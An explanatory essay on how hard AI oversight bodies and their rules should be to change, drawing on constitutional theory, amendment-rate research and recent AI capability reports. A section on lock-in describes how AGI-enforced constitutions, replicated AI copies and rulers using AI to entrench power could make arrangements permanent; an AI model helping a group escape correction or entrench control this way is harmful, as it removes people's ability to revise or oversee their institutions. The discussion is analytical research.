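# Entrenchment and Adaptability in the Design of AI Oversight Institutions

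## What are entrenchment and adaptability, and why does AI set them against each other?

An AI oversight institution checks what AI developers do. It may be a government regulator, a public institute that tests models, or a committee inside a company with a say over its releases. Its designers have to decide how hard the institution and its rules should be to change. If change is easy, a company that dislikes the oversight or a government that has promised fast growth can weaken the institution or close it. If change is hard, the institution may spend years applying rules written for systems nobody builds any more. Lawyers and political scientists have long studied this choice in constitutions, central banks and ordinary regulators. AI makes it harder because the technology changes quickly and the people with an interest in weak oversight have a great deal of money and influence.

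Entrenchment means making a rule or institution harder to change than an ordinary decision of the same kind. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes two forms. Formal entrenchment works through legal procedure. The US Constitution is the standard example, since an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Functional entrenchment works through politics, and the paper's example is Social Security, the American public pension. Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote, but it stays because it gave millions of people a reason to defend it. Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it.

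The distinction matters for AI law because American legislatures, as Levinson and Sachs explain, may not pass unrepealable statutes or require a supermajority to repeal one. Short of a constitutional amendment, anyone who wants a federal AI law to last has to rely largely on functional means. Their example is a coalition that has passed climate rules and expects to lose power. It could create tradeable emission permits, so that permit holders acquire a stake in the scheme, or give broad authority to a sympathetic agency that elections change only slowly.

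Adaptability is an institution's ability to revise its rules, powers or form when facts change. For example, because the flu virus mutates, health authorities review which strains to include in the vaccine each season, and they don't need a parliamentary vote to change them.

People want to limit that freedom because of two dangers, regulatory capture and short-term political pressure. Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it regulates, or another narrow interest, instead of the public. For example, North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered salons and kiosks without a dentist to stop whitening teeth, a service that dentists sold at higher prices. Short-term political pressure comes from people in office who want results before the next election and will accept greater harm afterwards. The standard example is a government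 that presses its central bank to cut interest rates in an election year, so that voters feel richer when they vote but face inflation later. A remedy for one danger can worsen the other, because ministers who cannot interfere with a regulator also cannot correct it if its industry captures it.

### What a founder can entrench

The founder of an oversight body can entrench five separate things, each to a different degree, so calling a regulator "entrenched" doesn't specify which part of it is hard to change.

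| What the founder fixes | What it settles | In a body that tests AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether there is a body at all | Only a new law can close it |
| Mandate | The purpose it serves | It exists to prevent large-scale harm, and has no duty to promote the industry |
| Powers | What it may do, and with what money and staff | It may inspect a model before release and block the release |
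| Independence | Who appoints, directs and dismisses its leaders | A minister may dismiss the director only for misconduct |
| Detailed technical rules | The measurements, thresholds and procedures it applies | Which tests a model must pass, and with what score |

These five go out of date at very different rates. The purpose of preventing large-scale harm will probably still make sense in twenty years, while a pass mark on a particular test may not last a year. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, already treats them somewhat differently. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) note in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the Act will be difficult to amend, but it contains procedures for changing certain key provisions and relies on outside standards and a code of practice for much of the detail.

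Fixing the upper rows of the table and leaving the last one open is not enough, because the rows depend on each other. A government can respect a body's existence, mandate and independence to the letter and still cut its budget by nine-tenths. Changing the technical rules can do as much damage with less publicity. If someone redraws the threshold so that no existing model falls under it, the body keeps all its powers but has nobody to use them on. The technical rules need the most frequent revision, but revising them can also be a way to get around the protections in the other rows.

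### Two errors

A design can fail by keeping a bad rule or by losing a good one. A rule may be bad from the start, because a lobby wrote it or its drafters misjudged the problem, or it may become bad when the facts change. Either way, every extra hurdle to changing it makes it last longer. The same hurdle protects a good rule against a company, a minister or a passing majority that finds it inconvenient. A hurdle that treats all proposals alike therefore cannot reduce one error without increasing the other.

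Legal scholars have argued over whether too much entrenchment is more worrying than too little. Sterk (2003) responded to two colleagues who thought legislatures should be free to pass laws that their successors could not repeal without special procedures. He objected that such laws let one generation bind the next and invite abuse by special interests, which would lock in their gains while they had the votes. This objection is serious for AI because the companies best placed to shape a first law are the ones it would regulate. But too little entrenchment is also a real problem. The main US federal instrument on AI safety, an executive order of October 2023, lasted less than fifteen months before a new president revoked it.

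The dangers of legislating too early and too late also differ in kind. Skladany argues in *Adaptive AI Laws* that early legislation risks lost discoveries, while if legislators wait, harm may already be under way and newly made billionaires may be "ready to capture future regulatory processes". A legislature can repeal a rule that slows research, and much of the research can then go ahead late, but some harms are irreversible. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders does most good at the outset, when officials know least, and may do little once the disease is everywhere. On that view, losing an oversight body for two years could matter a great deal even if a later government restored it in full. The strength of this argument depends on how likely such harms are, and informed people disagree widely about that.

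### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) traces the term to legal scholarship of the 2000s and early 2010s and pairs it with an older idea, the Collingridge dilemma of 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can steer it but do not know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded that it is hard to steer. This is a form of lock-in, a state in which an arrangement is impossible or very difficult to change. Both technologies and laws can become locked in, and a government that waits for certainty before it acts may end up with a locked-in technology.

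On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on one of the leading developers. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI), the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that the automation of research by AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. If so, there is no particular reason to expect the pace to settle at its present level.

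OpenAI, another leading developer, uses a narrower measure, the rate at which its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the rate at 46% in October, compared with 23% in March, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

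The third finding comes from an overseer's own testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can carry out attacks on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026 a model became the first to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI then built a series of harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models beat the hardest of these in every completed run, although it had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the result concerns what they are able to do. Of the three findings, this one bears most directly on institutional design, because a competent public body with technical staff needed harder tests in April and models had beaten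 the hardest of them by December.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI capabilities, which improve significantly from month to month, with major laws, which typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement. Multilateral rule-making also takes years, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The European Commission, for example, proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through that period, and the negotiators had to add provisions for a type of general-purpose model that the original proposal had hardly considered.

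Suppose that a rule fits the facts for *L* years after it takes effect, and that lawmakers then need *D* years to replace it. The rule is out of date for a share *D*/(*L* + *D*) of the time. If a new law takes three years and each rule fits for ten, the share is 3/13, or about 23%. If each rule fits for only one year, the share rises to 3/4. An agency that could rewrite the same rule in three months would reduce it to 20%. These numbers are illustrative, and they understate how often a legislature's rules are out of date, because they assume that a new law fits the facts on the day it takes effect even though drafting began three years before. If a rule fails after a fixed amount of technical progress, doubling the pace of AI halves *L*, and only a shorter *D* can make up for it.

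Law can adapt to some extent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) emphasises that legal systems change constantly, through new statutes, repeals and the interpretation of old words in new cases, but grants that AI systems very unlike today's would bring the pacing problem back. A broad duty to take reasonable care goes out of date more slowly than a numerical limit. The case for adaptability also does not depend on predicting that progress will speed up, since a rule written in expectation of rapid progress can be as badly wrong as one that ignored the possibility. Under the framework in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), institutions should remain usable whether progress slows, continues at its current rate or speeds up.

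Letting experts change the rules whenever they see fit would be the fastest way to adapt, but AI also creates strong reasons against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, competition penalises firms that delay a release for more testing, and governments increasingly regard AI as a matter of economic and strategic importance. Both conditions produce steady pressure to loosen whatever rules exist. Developers also hold much of the information needed to revise the rules sensibly. For its assessment, METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. An agency that updates its rules every few months would need such evidence just as often, and would have to get much of it from the companies it regulates.

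AI sets entrenchment and adaptability against each other because it changes quickly, so its rules need to be easy to revise as new facts emerge. That also makes it easier for people who want weaker rules for other reasons to get them. Making the rules harder to revise guards against this, but it also delays the revisions that new facts justify.

### Three tools

Institutional designers have worked on versions of this problem for more than two centuries, and three of their devices are especially relevant. An amendment rule is the procedure that a constitution, law or charter sets for changing itself. It lets founders choose how much agreement a change needs, and from whom. A sunset clause ends a law or body on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so a bad rule lapses if nobody will defend it. An independent agency is a public body whose leaders cannot be directed from day to day or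 dismissed at will by elected politicians. It can rewrite detailed rules quickly while staying outside the control of the government of the day.

Each device has a long record outside AI, and each can go wrong. A demanding amendment rule may preserve a mistake, a sunset date may give opponents an easy chance to end a good law, and an independent agency may drift towards its industry. The question is how far an AI oversight body can be both hard for companies or the government of the day to disable and easy to update, and which of its parts should be fixed, and by what means, to get as much of both as possible.

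## How hard should a rule be to change?

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, a question he believed nobody had raised before. He answered that it does not, because the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it and take its produce but does not own it. He argued that nobody can burden land with debts that outlast their own claim to it, and that a whole generation cannot do so either, since a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights. To work out how long a generation lasts, he used French mortality tables to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after that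 time, and that to enforce one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

Jefferson thought the power to repeal laws would make a later generation free only if a majority could always get its way, which happens under no form of government. The people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery and private interests sway their members. Making a law expire unless it is renewed shifts the burden of overcoming these obstacles from its critics to its supporters.

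Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the obstacles Jefferson saw to repealing a bad law would also make it hard to renew a good one in time, leaving no law at all. Most property rights rest on ordinary statutes, and Madison expected their value to fall as the expiry date approached. He also expected people to work and invest less steadily, and those who wanted to revive the old rules to fight those who wanted new ones. A constitution with an expiry date would lose the respect that comes with age, and might leave the country without a government for a while. Madison added that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that it is fair for people not yet born to pay part of a debt taken on to repel an invasion, because they benefit from it too.

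Madison's solution was tacit assent. If nobody actively objects to an established law, we may infer that people accept it. He thought no society could do without such an idea, because majority rule itself binds people who never voted to adopt it. Without tacit assent, everyone who came of age would have to approve every law afresh. But he did not reject Jefferson's principle altogether, and would have liked Congress to adopt it as "a salutary curb" on unjust burdens placed on later generations.

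Jefferson was right that repeal is a weak safeguard. Levinson and Sachs cite an estimate that a policy change supported by three-quarters of Americans has only a 39% chance of becoming law. That also supports Madison, since renewing an expiring law requires the approval of the same legislature. Choosing between permanent and temporary laws therefore means choosing what should happen when the legislature does nothing, which is often. The argument over principle had reached this point by 1790, and the record of sunset clauses shows how it works out in practice.

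### Binding oneself and binding others

Modern defenders of entrenchment usually start from the idea of precommitment, which means removing an option now because you expect to choose it wrongly later. The stock example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The philosopher Jon Elster did most to bring the story into political theory. On this view, a people adopts a constitution when it is calm to protect itself from what it might do in a panic. Central bank independence fits this view well, since governments can foresee that they will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election.

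Elster later became more doubtful, stressing in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as their opponents and successors, more than themselves. Stephen Holmes gave a stronger defence of fixed rules in *Passions and Constraint* (1995), arguing that some of them enable people to act, as rules of grammar enable them to speak. A majority can't decide anything without a settled way of holding elections and counting votes, and a generation that had to keep settling these procedures again would have less control over its affairs.

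Levinson and Sachs are not fully persuaded by a similar argument, that entrenching the basic structure of government has more benefits and fewer drawbacks than entrenching particular policies, because structure determines how decisions are made without determining their outcomes. American federalism, for example, makes some kinds of redistribution harder, so the people who entrenched it also entrenched a policy bias.

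Jeremy Waldron raises a deeper objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knows he will be out of his mind when he strains at the ropes, whereas citizens who quarrel about rights are sane and disagree in good faith. Waldron imagines a woman who wavers between religious beliefs. In a moment of conviction, she locks away her theology books and gives a friend the key, but when her doubts return she asks for it back. If the friend refuses, he is taking one side in an argument she is still having, rather than protecting her true self from temptation. Waldron adds that judges have to interpret a constitution, unlike a rope, and that they also disagree and settle their disagreements by voting. Binding citizens with a constitution therefore partly means handing the decision to a smaller group.

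For AI oversight, precommitment is most convincing where the temptation is predictable and the people who will face it agree now that giving in would be a mistake. A developer may sincerely support a rule against anyone releasing an untested model, and still want to skip the tests when a rival is about to launch. Other questions involve the kind of disagreement Waldron describes. Informed people disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, the files that let anyone run them, and they will probably continue to. A coalition that entrenched its answer would mainly be taking advantage of having held power first.

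### The price of agreement

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, treated the question of how much agreement a change should need as a problem of minimising costs. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule for a group of *N* people. The external cost is what that person expects to lose when the group decides against them. It is highest if any single member may act for everyone. For example, if any resident could order street repairs at the town's expense, the town would repair far too many streets, since whoever gave the order would pay only a small part of the bill. The external cost falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity, because everyone can then block whatever would hurt them.

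Decision-making costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement, move the other way. They rise slowly at first as the rule requires more votes, because a member who asks too much can be replaced by somebody else. They rise steeply near unanimity, because the others need the consent of every remaining voter, and each can profit by holding out. The best rule requires the number of votes, *K* out of *N*, that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

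As an invented example, let *k* be the share of the group that must agree, and suppose that external costs are 100(1 − *k*)² and decision-making costs are 50*k*². The total is lowest at *k* = 2/3, where it is about 33, compared with 37.5 under simple majority and 50 under unanimity. If a bad decision would do three times as much harm, so that external costs are 300(1 − *k*)², the best share rises to 6/7, or about 86%.

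Buchanan and Tullock concluded that people should want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and an easier rule for most ordinary public services. A country should therefore have several decision rules. They saw nothing special about simple majority, and no reason to think 51% much better than 49%. Their reasoning also supports protecting an AI regulator's mandate more than its test procedures, because a bad change to the mandate will usually do more harm. This is in addition to the fact that test procedures go out of date faster.

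Two features of the theory fit AI oversight poorly. Buchanan and Tullock count the value of bargains that people never strike as part of the decision-making cost. For AI, that part probably matters far more than the hours spent negotiating, since an outdated rule stays in force during the talks. More seriously, the theory assumes that people choose the voting rule without knowing which side they will be on later, like players who discuss the rules before a game starts. Buchanan and Tullock say that the theory has little relevance where lasting, predictable coalitions exist and one of them has a clear advantage at the outset. The leading AI developers already know that they will be regulated and roughly which decisions will cost them money, and their views on how easily a law should change will follow from that.

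They also assume that everybody agrees when the group chooses its rules. Legislatures usually pass an AI law by an ordinary majority. If that majority could require a two-thirds vote for repeal, the law would need more support to repeal than it needed to pass. Levinson and Sachs describe two common tests of entrenchment. The first, which such a law would meet, is whether an arrangement is harder to change than it was to create. By that test the US Constitution may hardly be entrenched at all, because its adoption also needed far more than a bare majority. The second is whether an arrangement can survive when a current majority wants to change it.

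### Laws that create their own defenders

A law's survival depends on more than the number of votes needed to change it. Levinson (2011) concluded in *Parchment and Politics* that formal entrenchment is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a rule last. Social Security, an ordinary statute, has survived for decades, while a constitutional right can change when a single Supreme Court justice switches sides. Madison had a similar worry about "parchment barriers", legal limits that nobody with power has a reason to defend.

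Levinson and Sachs treat Social Security as entrenched because it gave rise to an organised group strong enough to block changes that a present majority might want. They don't call a law entrenched if it lasts because most people still want it, as with the law against murder. They also leave aside the possibility that workers came to rely on their pensions and changed their preferences as a result, although people's dependence on the programme is a common explanation for its survival.

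Politicians can produce this effect by strengthening allies or weakening opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply restricted collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which tend to support Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Governments can also change who belongs to the political community, for example through immigration law, or move decisions to courts or international bodies.

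It is hard to predict which laws will become entrenched, and Levinson and Sachs say that social scientists have no reliable model for doing so. For example, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which gave cash to poor American families, seems to have discouraged its recipients from taking part in politics, partly because of how caseworkers treated them. This left the programme politically vulnerable.

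An AI safety regulator starts from a weak position here. The people who benefit most are those who would otherwise have suffered an accident, and they will never know who they are. Most of the cost falls on a few companies that are well aware of it. A law could create groups with a reason to defend it, such as firms that sell audits, insurers that rely on official test results, and developers that already comply and don't want to be undercut by rivals that don't. But auditors would defend the audits they know how to sell, including ones that no longer detect anything important.

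The tradeable permits in Levinson and Sachs's climate example have a similar drawback. A carbon tax has many policy advantages, but a coalition that wants its scheme to last has a reason to choose permits instead. Levinson and Sachs suggest that a formally entrenched carbon tax might be better than a less efficient scheme chosen for its staying power. If so, the usual American view, which condemns formal entrenchment but tolerates functional entrenchment, may lead to worse policy.

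### A worked example

A short formula can express the trade-off. The example and its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the works above. Suppose a legislature has adopted a rule and must decide how hard it should be to change.

- *p* is the chance that the rule turns out to be wrong.
- *a* is the chance that a justified change passes.
- *q* is the chance that somebody tries to repeal the rule although it is good.
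- *b* is the chance that such an attempt succeeds.
- *L1* is the loss if a wrong rule stays, and *L2* is the loss if a good rule goes.

Expected loss = *p*(1 − *a*)*L1* + (1 − *p*)*qbL2*

The two terms represent the two errors a design can make, which are keeping a bad rule and losing a good one. Let *L1* be 10, *L2* be 30 and *q* be 0.2. Losing a good rule is then three times as bad as keeping a bad one, and a good rule has a one in five chance of coming under attack.

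| Procedure | *a* | *b* | Loss if *p* = 0.3 | Loss if *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.66 | 2.14 |
| Rigid | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.82 | 5.78 |
| Discriminating | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.44 | 1.76 |

The rigid procedure does better than the flexible one if the rule is probably right, and much worse if it is probably wrong. The two are equal when the probability that the rule is wrong, *p*, is 0.375. So a legislature that is less than 62.5% confident in its rule should prefer the flexible procedure, even though it considers losing a good rule worse than keeping a bad one.

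This break-even point depends on how often good rules come under attack. With these two procedures, it is the value of *p* at which *p*/(1 − *p*) equals *qL2*/*L1*. If *q* doubles to 0.4, the break-even point rises to about 0.55, and if an attack is certain, it rises to 0.75. Supporters and critics of entrenchment may therefore agree about how likely a rule is to be wrong but disagree about the procedure because only one side expects a determined opponent.

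The discriminating procedure lets most justified changes through and stops most attacks. It beats both of the others unless the rule is almost certainly right (*p* below roughly 0.09) or very likely wrong (*p* above roughly 0.78). Its advantage comes from the gap between *a* and *b*. The other two procedures have a gap of only 0.1, so they treat good and bad proposals almost alike. A legislature may therefore gain more from improving how it judges proposals than from adjusting how hard the rule is to change.

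The model keeps *q* the same under every procedure, though an easy procedure probably attracts more attempts, and a very hard one may discourage people from proposing even justified changes. It also covers only repeal, so a low *b* is falsely reassuring if opponents can cut the enforcing body's budget instead. The theory of functional entrenchment predicts this substitution, since people who find one route closed will look for another.

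The value of *p* also depends on the procedure. Drafters may take more care over a rule they know will be hard to change, but opponents may fight harder against it, so that the law passes later or in a weaker form. The model also leaves out Madison's point that frequent change is harmful in itself, even when every change is an improvement, because companies and regulators have to keep adjusting. It leaves out time as well, though a rule may be right at first and go wrong later, and a wrong rule does harm for every year it lasts. Waldron would add that people who disagree about which rules are wrong won't agree on any of these values.

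### Rules that might never wear out

Jefferson and his successors all assumed that entrenched rules eventually wear out. Some researchers think advanced AI could change this. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work people can, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that would probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This argument is about feasibility, not about whether anyone will do it or whether the values would be good.

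In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains how AGI could remove some of the usual causes of institutional change. Arrangements have changed in the past partly because rulers die, cannot fully shape the next generation's values, and cannot build institutions that reliably do what they wanted. A dominant power that wanted to keep a constitution in force indefinitely could train an AGI to understand it and aim to enforce it. The power could then give that AGI control over the government, or make sure that every military and police system obeyed the constitution. Copies of the AGI stored in many places would protect against its destruction. As the systems in charge learned and changed, the original could be run again to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them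 what they had meant.

The group in power would not need all the tools for permanent control at the start. MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" to describe leaders who can secure their position for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. If this is right, the decisive moment may come well before anyone can make an institution permanent. He thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have such lasting effects.

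The lock-in argument faces several objections. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias responding to MacAskill's earlier work, the economist Robin Hanson doubted scenarios in which one AI system improves so fast that it leaves everybody else behind, and added that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in about a billion years. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”*, on the blog Cold Takes, he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and called his own discussion "pretty hand-wavy". The argument also assumes that developers will be able to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend, which many AI safety researchers doubt. Large organisations also tend to decay from within, and both sides can only guess whether AI could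 prevent that for centuries.

Whether institutions could last billions of years matters little for the design of oversight institutions, because a mistake that lasted fifty years would be bad enough. Hanson's doubt that a single system would dominate is more relevant, since rivals are one of the main reasons bad arrangements end. MacAskill answers that a country could entrench its own constitution within its borders, and that two countries could bind each other through an AI-enforced treaty.

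The harm from a mistake depends on how long it lasts. If a wrong rule has a 20% chance of being corrected each year, it lasts five years on average. At 1% it lasts a hundred years, and at 0.1% a thousand. Suppose that in the worked example the longer duration raises *L1* from 10 to 200 and changes nothing else. The break-even point between the rigid and flexible procedures falls from 0.375 to about 0.03, so the legislature would have to be about 97% sure of its rule before choosing the rigid procedure.

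But the same reasoning applies to the loss of a good rule. *L2* would rise if a government abolished AI oversight and then used AI to entrench itself. If both losses rise by the same factor, the break-even point does not move, but every error does more harm, so a procedure that separates good changes from bad ones becomes more valuable.

AI enforcement could also block the way old rules have most often adapted. According to Levinson and Sachs, the US Constitution has changed mainly because judges, politicians and the public came to read the same words differently, and less through formal amendment. An AI enforcer that checked each new reading against the original understanding would prevent this by design. Tacit assent would also no longer justify keeping a rule. Madison could treat silence as acceptance because people were able to object. MacAskill describes future populations whose rulers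 have designed them to approve of the regime, and their lack of dissent would not be evidence of whether a rule was good.

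## Do constitutional amendment rules control change?

The worked example assumed that a legislature can decide how often proposals for change succeed by choosing the procedure. National constitutions are the best test of that assumption. Almost every country has one, their amendment rules range from a simple parliamentary majority to the consent of several bodies plus a referendum, and researchers have dated their amendments and replacements back to 1789. If demanding rules make change rare, the founder of an oversight body can rely on them for protection, but otherwise has to look elsewhere. Political scientists have disagreed for thirty years about whether such rules do make change rare.

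### Measuring how hard a constitution is to amend

The statistical work began with Lutz's *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), which examined every amendment in the fifty American states since 1776 and checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. Lutz scored each amendment procedure for difficulty and compared the scores with how often the constitution had been amended. Constitutions tended to have fewer amendments when the procedure was harder and more when the text was longer. He also inferred that a long-lived constitution with few amendments must be changing in some other way, such as through judicial interpretation.

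Other researchers built their own indices. Some graded countries by the size of the majority required, others counted the bodies that had to agree, and La Porta and colleagues gave a point for each of several hurdles, such as a referendum or a vote in two successive legislatures. These indices agreed poorly. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton 2015) compared the main ones in pairs and found only three pairs with a correlation above 0.5. An index that Ginsburg and Melton had helped build correlated negatively with another.

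Tsebelis (2021) argues in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* that constitution-writers have two main ways to make amendment hard, requiring larger majorities or requiring more bodies to agree, and tend to use one in place of the other. Among countries where a single body decides, 89% require at least a two-thirds majority, compared with 52% of those where three bodies must agree. Bulgaria and Mongolia require three-quarters of one chamber, while Denmark and Ireland require simple majorities in three separate votes. An index based on majorities will therefore rank Bulgaria well above Denmark, and an index based on the number of bodies will do the reverse.

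Even careful coders can disagree about how hard a single country's constitution is to amend. Garoupa and Botelho (2021), in *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules*, class Spain among the countries with a difficult procedure, whereas Tsebelis's index puts it among the easiest. Amending most provisions of Spain's constitution requires three-fifths of both chambers, but amending the most important ones requires two-thirds of both, then an election, then two-thirds of both new chambers, then a referendum. Tsebelis scores only the procedure that a constitution lists first, which in Spain is the easier one.

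### Amendment culture

Ginsburg and Melton thought the problem went beyond bad indices. They compared 790 past and present constitutions and found that no feature of the amendment procedure had a statistically significant effect on how often countries amended. Constitutions that required larger majorities even had slightly more amendments. Ginsburg and Melton proposed that amendment culture matters more, meaning the attitudes people in a country share about whether amending the constitution is desirable, regardless of the proposal. Nobody had surveyed these attitudes, so they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy, and this predicted the current rate better than any rule did.

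The idea fits some well-known cases. The British Parliament can alter any part of the constitution by ordinary majority, yet British politicians mostly handle constitutional matters with restraint. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, call this a rigidity that comes from culture and practice rather than from an entrenched document. They are more doubtful about the measure, because they think a single number taken from an earlier constitution cannot represent the many interacting habits and institutions that make up culture.

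The finding was still very influential. Several scholars proposed measuring a constitution's flexibility by its amendment rate instead of its written rules. That makes the original question unanswerable, because the amendment rate cannot be used to explain itself. *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2019) takes a more promising approach and measures attitudes separately, using national scores for traits such as individualism and discomfort with uncertainty. But those scores come from surveys of IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s, who may not have been typical of their countries.

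### The reply

Tsebelis objects that controlling for the culture measure, the amendment rate under the previous constitution, may hide the effect of amendment rules. Democracies that replace their constitutions usually keep the same rules or very similar ones, so the earlier amendment rate may already reflect the effect of those rules. Similarly, diet will seem not to affect weight if a researcher controls for each person's weight last year, because most people eat much as they did a year ago.

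The American score is zero because the previous US constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended, as Richard Albert points out in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* Americans in the 1780s wanted to amend the Articles, but every state had to agree, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked a federal import duty. The score therefore probably reflects the unanimity rule rather than the American attitudes it is supposed to measure.

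Tsebelis then built a new index from the idea of veto players, the people or bodies that must agree to a change. It adds up the share of votes needed in each elected body that must approve an amendment. Greece needs three-fifths in one parliament and a simple majority in the next, which gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. If a legislature has two chambers, the index raises the score in proportion to how differently the parties are represented in them. Germany needs two-thirds of both chambers, and their composition differs by 0.281 on his measure, so its score is 2/3 × 1.281, or about 0.85. Smaller obstacles, such as a quorum or a second reading, add 0.01 each. Scores ranged from 0.5 to 1.51, with an average of 0.88.

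He applied the index only to democracies, 94 of them, because he thought a dictator's constitution constrains nobody and so can't explain anything. Rigid constitutions did have fewer amendments, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in rigidity, a typical difference between countries, went with a fall of about a third of a standard deviation in the amendment rate. With rigidity as the only explanatory variable, the share of the variation explained is the square of that coefficient, or about 11%.

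Tsebelis also thought that researchers were wrong to count every amendment equally, since politicians will fight much harder over a new system of government than over a tidied-up clause. He asked specialists on each country to classify its amendments as fundamental, significant or insignificant. Between one and six specialists answered for most countries, and his own team rated the amendments where nobody did.

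Tsebelis argues that a rigid constitution should have few amendments, while a flexible one may have many or few, depending on whether people want change. A straight line fits such data badly at the flexible end, so a researcher who looks only at the line may conclude that rules hardly matter. Tsebelis therefore tested whether rigidity lowers both the average amendment rate and the spread around it (statisticians call unequal spread heteroskedasticity). It did, and the evidence was stronger for important amendments than for all amendments together. On this account, flexibility is necessary for frequent major change but does not produce it.

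This is a better way to pose the question, though the test makes the theory look somewhat stronger than it is. Amendment rates cannot fall below zero, so countries with a low average must have similar rates, and part of the difference in spread would appear whatever the reason for the low average. For fundamental amendments, most of the index's explanatory power came from the spread.

In *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, a chapter of his book *Changing the Rules* (2025), Tsebelis repeated the test on 103 democracies with similar results. His estimates imply that a country of average rigidity passes amendments in about one year in four, and one whose procedure also includes a referendum in about one year in nine. The result for all amendments weakens under stricter definitions of democracy. The probability of seeing a pattern this strong by chance is 9.6% with 72 countries and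 5.6% with the 35 most democratic, both above the usual 5% threshold. The result for significant and fundamental amendments combined holds under every definition.

### Trust, and the case of India and Spain

A third group of political scientists asked why countries with similar amendment rules differ so much in how often they amend their constitutions. They looked at social capital, meaning civic participation and trust, because amendments take organising and bargaining, which are easier for people who trust each other and already belong to groups. They tested this on survey data from 57 democracies, on yearly data for 80 democracies, and on proposals and ratifications in the American states between 1987 and 2009. More rigid amendment rules reduced amendments, as Tsebelis had found. Civic activism and trust in political institutions increased them, while membership of voluntary groups made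 no clear difference.

India and Spain both have flexible constitutions, at the 10th and 13th percentiles of Tsebelis's rigidity index, but India's amendment rate is over ten times Spain's. India has amended its constitution more than a hundred times since 1950, while Spain amended its 1978 constitution only twice in its first 35 years. India ranked 22nd of 59 countries for people's confidence in their government, and Spain ranked 55th. Indians were also far more likely to belong to organisations, and Spaniards scored higher only on taking part in demonstrations.

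The comparison shows that similar rules can go with very different amounts of change, but it can't show that trust is the reason. India's constitution is the longest of any country's, at about 115,000 words according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, and Lutz had already found that longer constitutions need more amendments. The social capital study adjusts for length across its whole sample, but that adjustment isn't possible with only two countries. One party also dominated the Indian parliament for decades, which is another possible explanation.

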